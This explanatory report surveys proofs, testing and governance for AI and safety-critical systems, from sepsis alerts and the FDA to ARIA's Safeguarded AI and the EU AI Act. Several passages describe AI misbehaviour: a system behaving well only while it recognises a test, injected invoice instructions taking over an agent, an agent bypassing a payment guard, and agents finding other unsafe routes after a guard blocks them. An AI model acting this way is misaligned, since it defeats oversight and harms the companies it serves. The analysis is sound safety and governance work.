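The results look worse for individual predictions than for whole hospital stays, because the model produces a new prediction every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUC was 0.86 for whole stays but 0.62 for individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more accurate.

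Alerts can also affect the data that researchers use to judge them. A doctor who sees an alert may order blood cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis includes these orders, so they can help make a false alarm look correct. An alert that leads to early treatment may also prevent organ failure and then count as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that neither effect was large. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

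By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Accurate answers and better care

AI systems can now diagnose difficult written cases far better than individual doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. *Science* published the study that October. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

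The emergency cases are probably the better guide to ordinary practice, since the journal chooses unusually hard cases. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, whereas a doctor with a baffling patient would normally consult specialists. The simulation also did not cover treatment or patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

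An accurate system does not automatically make doctors more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This was one trial, with written cases and a model that is now old, but it suggests that the doctors either did not use GPT-4 well or did not trust it when it was right. Trusting AI too much is also dangerous. In other experiments that the paper reviews, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and training in AI did not prevent this.

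The best evidence from real care comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or to a process in which AI sorted the images by risk, so that most needed only one radiologist. Sánchez gives the results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
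| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The second row of the table matters because finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so treating them does more harm than good. If the extra cancers found were dangerous, fewer should appear between screenings. The number did fall, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial shows that AI can save radiologists' time without letting more cancers through. It does not yet show that AI saves lives, because it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

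### Skills after AI assistance

Doctors are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, as the backup controller does in a Simplex design. Unlike the controller, though, doctors might get worse from lack of practice.

Colonoscopy is a good setting for studying this effect. Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, endoscopists in a trial at 12 English hospitals found adenomas in 56.6% of patients when they used AI and 48.4% when they didn't.

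*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. After its introduction, the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

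The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, so something else could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so endoscopists may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that such experienced endoscopists could lose a skill in three months.

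A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for inexperienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI, but they showed no clear lasting gain or loss.

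The Norwegian trial is stronger because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same people for longer. But it doesn't entirely rule out the Polish result. It included only six experienced endoscopists, so its margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. It also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a loss of skill at finding them. In Poland, too, endoscopists kept switching between days with and without AI. They may have come to expect its help without losing any ability, in which case hospitals could respond by scheduling regular periods without it.

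### Which software the FDA reviews

In the United States, diagnostic software that counts as a medical device needs FDA authorisation or an exemption. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). None appears to use generative AI.

Most of these devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which is for devices of moderate risk. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and tested performance to one already on sale. A company can therefore get scan-reading software cleared by showing that it performs about as well as an older product, without showing that either helps patients. Novel devices of low or moderate risk have a separate route, and high-risk devices need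 full approval with clinical evidence.

Some software that supports doctors' decisions does not count as a device at all. It must meet four conditions in a 2016 law, which the law firm Covington (2026) summarises in its account of the guidance the FDA issued that January. The software must:

- not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors
- display or analyse medical information
- make recommendations to health professionals
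- let the professional review the reasons for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software

A program that reads brain scans fails the first condition, so it is a device. A program that suggests a drug based on symptoms and medical history can meet all four. Under the earlier guidance, it had to offer several options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against a program that offers a single option when only one is clinically appropriate, but it does not explain how developers should decide when that is the case.

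The FDA also considers that doctors may be unable to review the reasons properly when a decision is urgent. Sepsis alerts seem to involve such decisions, although the agency has not defined "time-critical". It has authorised at least one sepsis predictor, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which had an AUC of 0.81 in an external test reported in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*.

The fourth condition concerns what the software allows doctors to do, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors rarely check the reasons. The experiments on wrong AI advice suggest that many would not notice a mistake. The guidance does not mention AI, so it leaves open whether a chatbot's explanation of its own advice would meet the condition.

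### One update, step by step

A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to a device. This rule suits a metal implant better than a neural network that its developers could improve every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to agree on changes with the FDA in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely effects.

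Suppose a company sells a cleared program that detects bleeding in brain scans, and wants it to work with a new brand of scanner. The plan it submits with its original application might contain:

1. **The change.** The company may retrain the network on scans from the new brand. The program will still detect only bleeding.
2. **The method.** The company will test each new version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. It must detect at least 92% of bleeds and correctly clear at least 88% of the other scans. On each brand already in use, it must not detect significantly fewer bleeds than the current version.
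3. **The effects.** Training on the new scanner could make the network worse on the old ones. The company will therefore report results by brand and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

If the first new version detects 94% of bleeds, clears 90% of the other scans and does equally well on every scanner brand, the company can release it without another application, as long as it follows the plan's rules for telling users. If the next version detects 95% overall but misses more bleeds on an older scanner, the company must not release it. If the company wants the program to detect blood clots as well, it must submit a new application, because the plan covers only bleeding.

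A program could enforce all of this by refusing to install any version that had failed a test, but the test has to be large enough. With only 200 bleeds in the test set, a measured detection rate of 94% could be wrong by about three percentage points in either direction, so a version whose true rate was below 92% could pass.

### Lighter or stricter rules

The best argument for lighter rules is that delay can harm patients. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. If an AI tool could prevent some of those errors, every month of review would harm patients it could have helped. Supporters of lighter rules also argue that existing law is flexible enough. The FDA can exempt types of moderate-risk device from review before sale, and it has considered doing so for several kinds of AI in radiology.

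People who want stricter rules can point to recalls. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and other universities reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 that manufacturers had issued 182 recalls covering 60 of 950 authorised AI devices. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical testing. These figures are hard to interpret because a recall may be only a software fix, and hospitals may hardly use some of the devices without recalls. But the early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that appeared soon afterwards.

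The US Government Accountability Office recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify any new powers it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress has since told the FDA to report on whether it needs more authority to monitor these devices after sale, and the FDA has asked the public how to measure their performance in real use.

The sepsis studies support monitoring more than they support longer reviews before sale. A test at MetroHealth would not have predicted the results at Michigan, and neither hospital's test would have shown how well the model worked after its patients changed. Yet Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such models without testing them on their own patients. The FDA could exempt more low-risk tools from review if someone had to measure how well they worked at each hospital and publish the results. Small hospitals may not have the staff to do this, so the companies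 that sell the software would probably have to.

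## How far cheaper proofs and wider guarantees could reach

Some of the limits described in earlier sections came from the cost of proofs. Knight Capital could have proved that its order program never bought more shares than a customer wanted, but such a proof took specialists months or years, and few firms would have paid for it. Other limits have little to do with cost: a hospital with an unlimited budget for proofs would still have no exact definition of sepsis to give the verifier. AI is now making proofs much cheaper, which makes these two kinds of limits easier to tell apart.

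### The falling price of a proof

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. Most tasks involved a single function. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean (a proof assistant and programming language). On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

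By August 2026, researchers were testing agents on whole projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave agents 43 projects, with 2,705 specifications in total and 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, wrote and proved everything in 27 of the projects. It proved 87% of all the specifications, but often failed to find invariants that many functions had to share. Stronger models have come out since, so the best agents would probably score higher now.

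The most striking result is a complete operating-system kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small kernel written for teaching. Their proof is about the compiled program running on a detailed model of the processor. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. Here is how it compares with the seL4 proof of 2009:

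| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof and specification | 200,000 | 1.27 million |
| Human effort | 20 person-years | two people, 102 days |

The xv6 team spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus server rental. The comparison with seL4 slightly overstates how much effort the agents saved, because almost half of the seL4 effort went into reusable tools, while the xv6 team could start from an existing logic for concurrent programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also experts, and they had to design the main abstractions themselves because the agents were bad at it. Still, even if seL4's work on tools is excluded, xv6 took less than a tenth of the human effort.

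Proofs have also become easier to maintain. De Millo and colleagues doubted in 1979 that proofs could keep up with changing software. Each time the xv6 team changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours.

Agents can also do much harder mathematics than most safety proofs need. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as one sign of this. That proof is far harder than proving an invariant for a water tank or a trading limit.

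### Proofs that succeed by saying too little

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A verifier will accept a program that always returns 0, even when the list is 5, 3 and 7. A proper specification requires that the result be in the list and be at least as large as every entry. With only the first condition, the program could return 3, and with only the second, it could return 1,000.

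In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) use this example and then measure how often AI-written programs have similar gaps. They rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, and ran it on 164 standard problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs included no statement of what the result should be, because the earlier system's instructions had not asked for one. For those programs, the verifier had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The 99.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how many programs were correct.

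Requiring a specification helps, but verified programs can still fail. In a system that Vempaty and colleagues built, every verified program had to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Experts can miss the same kind of gap. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to file away the plans for finished work. The agent replied that one part was unfinished because the theorem about surviving a power failure was vacuous. The theorem assumed that the disk held a fresh copy of the original files after every restart, so it did not cover files that a crash might damage. Agents had recorded this earlier in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

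People therefore still have to read the final theorem and everything it depends on. For xv6, that means about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of a processor model that others wrote. This is far less than the whole proof, but the proof checker cannot do this reading for them. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) likewise argues that generative AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce without, by itself, making them easier to trust.

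Agents can help with this reading. In the *Vero* project, they could submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and they found errors that human reviewers had missed. However, this method catches only specifications that are too strict, because one that is too weak is easy to satisfy and gives the reviewer no sign of a problem.

For some jobs, an existing program can serve as the specification. Ye, Ghai and colleagues asked agents to speed up 189 functions and prove that each new version always gives the same result as the old. The agents succeeded with 156, although the typical speedup was only about 12%. The new version must reproduce the old one's errors too, so this works best for software that people already trust.

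### Guaranteed safe AI

If proofs become cheap, developers could try to prove much more than that a program is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of sufficiently capable AI systems to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, much as designers of aircraft and nuclear plants must meet strict standards. They call this "guaranteed safe AI". Their case against relying on tests is roughly this:

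1. Tests support a conclusion only about conditions similar to the tests.
2. A capable AI system will meet new conditions, partly because AI itself changes the world.
3. The system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.
4. So tests alone cannot justify high confidence. A proof can cover conditions that nobody tested, provided that the world model includes them.

AI has been compared with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but bridge engineers could measure steel and loads, and nobody has comparable measurements for most of what a general-purpose AI system might affect.

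The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, had gone further in 2023, arguing that building AI that provably meets human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controllable artificial general intelligence. Hardware would run only code that came with a proof of compliance. An untrusted AI system could still design a machine or propose an action, but it would have to supply a proof that a simple, trusted program could check. The certified-control monitor for cars uses the same idea on a small scale.

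### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple led the programme at first, and the original plan was to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

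ARIA has since dropped much of this. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models would probably soon have the necessary skills. The agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this had proved wrong.

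Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme, has taken over as director. She adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools that let AI agents produce verified software, starting with cybersecurity.

Those tools are still under development. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work on supermartingale certificates, which provide guarantees for systems that behave randomly and resemble the Lyapunov functions used for control systems. Such a certificate gives each state a number that is never negative and never rises on average as the system runs. If the number starts at 1 and is at least 1,000 in every harmful state, the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is at most 1 in 1,000. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains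 and built mathematical models of their work. Such models are a necessary step, but they don't guarantee anything yet.

The current call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* will give new cybersecurity teams £2.5–3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The teams will build software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it. ARIA has not yet announced the first winners.

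Starting with software makes sense because its environment is easier to model than a power grid's and attackers are improving quickly. Ammann points to a US military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a helicopter. But verifying software would not show that anyone can guarantee what a general-purpose AI system does in the physical world. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann also warns that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard.

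### What the critics say is missing

Critics had doubted the wider plan from the start. Andrew Dickson published a long critique in 2024. That October, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, made several of the same points in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

Dickson argues that a proof needs exact rules, that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set, and that the rules of a society are even less clear. Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable models for their own fields. The physicists' laws are of little practical use for such proofs. Calculating even an oxygen nucleus directly from them has been beyond supercomputers, so a proof about a drug cannot start from them.

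The engineers' models are a better answer, especially when combined with Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that a world model should, where feasible, over-approximate what could happen. The proof about the water tank needs an upper limit on the inflow, but not a theory of rainfall. This approach works when somebody can justify a limit narrow enough to be useful, which nobody can do for how millions of people will react to a persuasive chatbot.

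Dickson adds that even with perfect rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. The usual answer is to prove the property for a range of conditions. This requires more cautious choices, such as basing vancomycin doses on the smallest plausible body volume. A system can also check its model against new measurements while it runs, as Ammann's plan proposes, but this helps only if the system can still reach a safe state after detecting that the model is wrong.

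Some harms are also very hard to specify. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to other computers, and an unusual sequence of them crashes an old hospital database. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe every computer the program could reach, including undiscovered faults. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "cause" are difficult to formalise, and suggest defining harm separately for each use or working with several specifications at once. Both suggestions help when people can list the outcomes they fear.

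Omohundro would instead design the database so that no sequence of requests can crash it. He gives the same answer to people who cite undecidability. Designing for verification is the most convincing reply to the critics, and ARIA's move to cybersecurity follows the same reasoning. But this approach guarantees much less, because the proof covers one database rather than the AI system, which can still do damage wherever nobody has installed a verified replacement.

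Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. A runtime guard avoids this problem. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software can replace general AI systems, since machine learning will remain better at many tasks. And if a company releases an AI system that only gives advice, users can easily write a loop that carries out the advice automatically.

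If users did this, a proof checker placed between the AI system and the world would still work, but only as long as they kept it in place. Somebody would have to make them do so, and ARIA no longer expects the necessary international agreement to come in time.

### Whether a machine can prove that DNA is safe

DNA-synthesis machines make DNA to order, and biosecurity experts worry that someone could use them to make parts of a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds says that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring these machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a proof would have to cover a new molecule's effects in every body it might enter.

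If the property is "harmless to humans", Hatfield-Dodds is right, even if the thousand years is a figure of speech. Cheaper proofs would not help, because we lack the necessary biological knowledge.

Omohundro's advice to design for verification suggests a narrower property. Suppose experts keep a list of dangerous sequences, and the machine compares every stretch of 50 letters in an order with the list. Engineers could prove that the machine never makes DNA containing a listed stretch. They would need the usual assumptions about the hardware, but none about biology. Experts would still have to support the list with laboratory evidence and keep it up to date.

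The list can also cause this design to fail. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that existing screening software missed many of them. Suppliers then improved the software. A machine with a perfect proof would still have let the same sequences through until somebody updated its list or comparison method.

A more conservative machine would make only sequences that experts had already approved. Nobody would need to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, but the machine would block a great deal of research. Laboratories would ask for exceptions, and someone would have to decide which to grant. With either design, customers could go to a manufacturer whose machines have no such check, unless the law required one.

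### What an AI agent is allowed to do

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a payment system or an e-mail program. Ordinary software executes each call, so engineers can put a runtime guard at that point. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked better permission systems for agents third among AI security priorities and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from these recommendations.

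Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. The guard allows payments only to approved accounts, and only up to £5,000 a day in total. The second rule is an invariant like the trading firm's exposure limit. The guard can also remember what has happened. If the agent must never send messages outside the company after opening a confidential file, the rule is:

G(opened_confidential → G ¬send_outside)

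Engineers can prove that the guard enforces these rules for every sequence of calls, even if an invoice contains hidden instructions that take control of the model. The proof assumes that every action passes through the guard. If the agent can run its own programs on a computer that stores the bank password, it can bypass the guard.

Suppose an approved supplier bills the company £4,900 for goods that never arrived, and the agent pays. The payment obeys every rule, but a careful clerk would have checked the delivery first. The company could require the guard to find a delivery record before each payment, and engineers could prove that the guard enforces this rule too. The record might still be false, or the payment might leave too little money for that day's wages. The rules leave out facts and aims that determine whether a permitted payment is wise, and each new rule covers only a problem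 that someone has already thought of.

Research on real agents shows similar difficulties. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Guards that check agents' actions as they run are the most mature method, but their guarantees cover single steps or short sequences.

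In one of the studies, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest certainty rating. But the result makes sense, since a guard that can only refuse does not help the agent find a better action.

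The guard can also hold unusual payments until a person approves them. Engineers can prove that no such payment goes through without approval, but not that the person looked at the invoice.

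## Governance instruments that carry what a proof leaves out

To find out whether the clerk who approves an agent's unusual payments really reads the invoices, a company could plant a false one now and then. It could also make a named manager answer for the results. Measures of this kind do five jobs that a proof leaves undone:

| Job | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Choosing the property | Laws and technical standards, such as the UN driving rules |
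| Setting acceptable risk | Limits on failure rates, written risk criteria |
| Checking assumptions | Independent review, as SR 26-2 recommends to banks; tests before each update, as in the FDA's change plans |
| Learning from failure | Incident reports, and investigations like those into the 737 MAX |
| Assigning responsibility | Named managers, liability, insurance |

A safety case brings much of this together in one document.

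### A safety case for a drug pump

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case as consisting of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that the system or its surroundings have some property. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the lower claims together establish the top one.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a pump that gives patients a painkiller. The top claim is that the risk of a harmful overdose on a particular ward is acceptably low. Four claims support it:

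| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software never commands more than 5 mg in any hour | A machine-checked proof |
| The pump delivers at most 5% more than the software commands | Tests of 300 pumps |
| Patients on this ward can safely receive 6 mg in an hour | Clinical studies and the chief pharmacist's judgement |
| Staff notice and act if any of this stops being true | A daily comparison of drug used with drug commanded; the chief pharmacist must review the differences and can withdraw the pumps |

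If the first two claims are true, a patient receives at most 5.25 mg in an hour, which is safe if the third claim is also true. The fourth covers changes after the pumps arrive, such as wear. If pumps had delivered 25% too much in the tests, a patient could receive 6.25 mg in an hour, and the safety case would fail even though the proof would still be valid.

The tests also limit what the hospital can claim. If a random sample of 300 pumps all pass, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of pumps exceed the limit, but it can't conclude that none do. The top claim is therefore about acceptable risk, and somebody has to be responsible for catching the occasional bad pump.

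### How a safety case can mislead

The most dangerous mistake in this case may be one that none of the four claims covers. A patient might be taking sedative tablets, and then even 5 mg could be too much. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the engineering effort. Engineers can look for these assumptions with an established method called HAZOP, in which they ask what would happen if each piece of information were late, wrong or absent. Asking this about the patient's medication record would probably lead them to consider the tablets. For AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest extra questions, such as what would happen if an output were biased or a lie.

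They also want evidence that any code not derived from a requirement does no harm. Knight Capital's abandoned Power Peg function was code of this kind.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, is harder to deal with. People who write a safety case have to show that the system is safe, and they usually believe it is. In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had treated it as paperwork. About 40% of the hazards listed in the safety case were still marked "open" when the contractor handed it over.

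Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe rather than that it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's version of this is "dialectical examination", in which reviewers raise objections to the safety case and its authors have to answer them. The hospital could pay an outside pharmacist to write the strongest argument against the pump. This would work best if the pharmacist had nothing to lose by finding a flaw.

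Reviewers will still miss things, so safety also depends on learning from incidents in use. In commercial aviation, operators report incidents promptly, investigators examine them dispassionately, and authorities can order corrections. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

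Gradual release reduces the testing needed before a system is first used. A new system with few copies might run for only 100,000 hours in its first year. If engineers are already 95% confident that it has no faults, about 10,000 hours of testing without a failure is enough to justify that first year of use, and experience from that year helps justify the next. But the first users bear more risk than later ones, and a software update can make the earlier hours much less informative.

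### Certifying a failure rate from samples

A safety case also needs somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set a tolerable failure rate in advance, along with the range of conditions in which it applies. An auditor would then use samples to calculate an upper limit on the actual rate, without needing to see inside the system.

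Suppose the authority tolerates one failure in 1,000 and wants 99% confidence that the true rate is no higher. The calculation is the same one used to find how many miles a driverless fleet must drive without a death. Here it requires about 4,600 random tests without a failure, which is practical.

Levy and Perl's main example is much more demanding. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and apply it to the camera network in a car's emergency braking system. They propose to calculate the number of samples from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value:

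n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Here 1 − α is the confidence and t is the margin of error, which can't exceed the tolerable rate. The paper notes that developers can calculate n in advance, but it doesn't calculate n itself. If the tolerable rate is one failure in a billion images and the confidence is 99%, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, the audit would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures directly, as in the simpler example, would take 4.6 billion images without a failure.

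Their tool, RoMA, needs far fewer samples to estimate the risk around any one image. It disturbs the image at random many times, for instance with simulated glare, and each time records the network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the auditor can calculate the chance of a score more extreme than any in the sample. For example, if the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score above 0.50 is more than six standard deviations above the average and occurs about once in a billion times.

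But a sample of 1,000 scores will rarely include one even four standard deviations above the average, so it can't show whether the distribution is still normal at six. RoMA does test for normality, and Levy and Perl report that language models often fail this test when their inputs are disturbed with typing errors. But the test can't check the far tail, which matters most, so the figure of one in a billion would come mainly from the assumption of normality.

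The certificate also assumes that disturbances are random rather than chosen by an attacker, that the sample represents the images the car will encounter, and that conditions don't change. Levy and Perl acknowledge these limits. Less obviously, the method starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a network that missed 5% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could pass unless the auditor counted those misses separately.

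The proposal is most convincing for modest failure rates, which an auditor can check by counting failures. It also usefully forces an authority to publish a number. Levy and Perl compare that number to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains no such number. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. The second covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, including many medical devices. Cars and aircraft come under a separate part of Annex I, so most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly, and the EU is meant to add similar requirements to the laws that cover them.

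The duties for Annex III were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now in force, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives, are:

- 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III
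- 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products

Medical devices already have their own safety law, so by August 2027 the Commission must specify where such laws give equal protection and manufacturers do not have to meet the duplicate requirement.

Standards turn the Act's general duties into requirements an assessor can check. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The first such standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its systems. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Drafts on risk management and logging went out for comment in May, and CEN-CENELEC's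 *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 as the planned publication date for the logging standard.

Even with all the standards in place, each duty will leave something to judgement:

| Duty | What an assessor can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Whether the company set criteria for acceptable risk and applied them | Whether the criteria are strict enough |
| Data quality | Whether the company looked for gaps and bias | Whether the data are representative enough |
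| Logging | Whether the system records the required events | Whether the records are enough to explain a failure |
| Accuracy | Whether measured errors match the documentation | How many errors are acceptable |
| Human oversight | Whether a person can stop the system | Whether that person will notice a mistake |

Engineers could prove some entries in the middle column, for example that a program always writes a record before it rejects an applicant. The Act is vaguest in the right-hand column. *Article 9* requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The draft risk standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), tells companies to set objective criteria for this but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could therefore both follow the standard even if one sells a credit model that wrongly rejects 5% of reliable borrowers and the other sells one that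 wrongly rejects 15%. Companies that sell credit models will also normally assess their own compliance, whereas most medical AI needs an outside assessor.

There are good reasons not to set a single numerical risk limit in a standard that covers everything from recruitment software to heart monitors. Requiring companies to minimise every risk would not work either, because they can nearly always reduce risk further by spending more. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the original proposal's approach unworkable and argued that judgements of acceptable risk should take account of cost and reasonableness. The final Act requires companies to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Authorities could still publish limits for particular uses, beginning with those where failures are easy to count.

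### Making the company pay

Liability gives companies a reason to check assumptions that no regulator has thought of. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

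A proof about an insulin pump's software would not protect the manufacturer from liability if a badly made sensor caused an overdose. The manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty software update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Victims often can't find out what went wrong inside a complex product, so courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, or if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes the product was defective. Breaking the AI Act could therefore make a company easier to sue.

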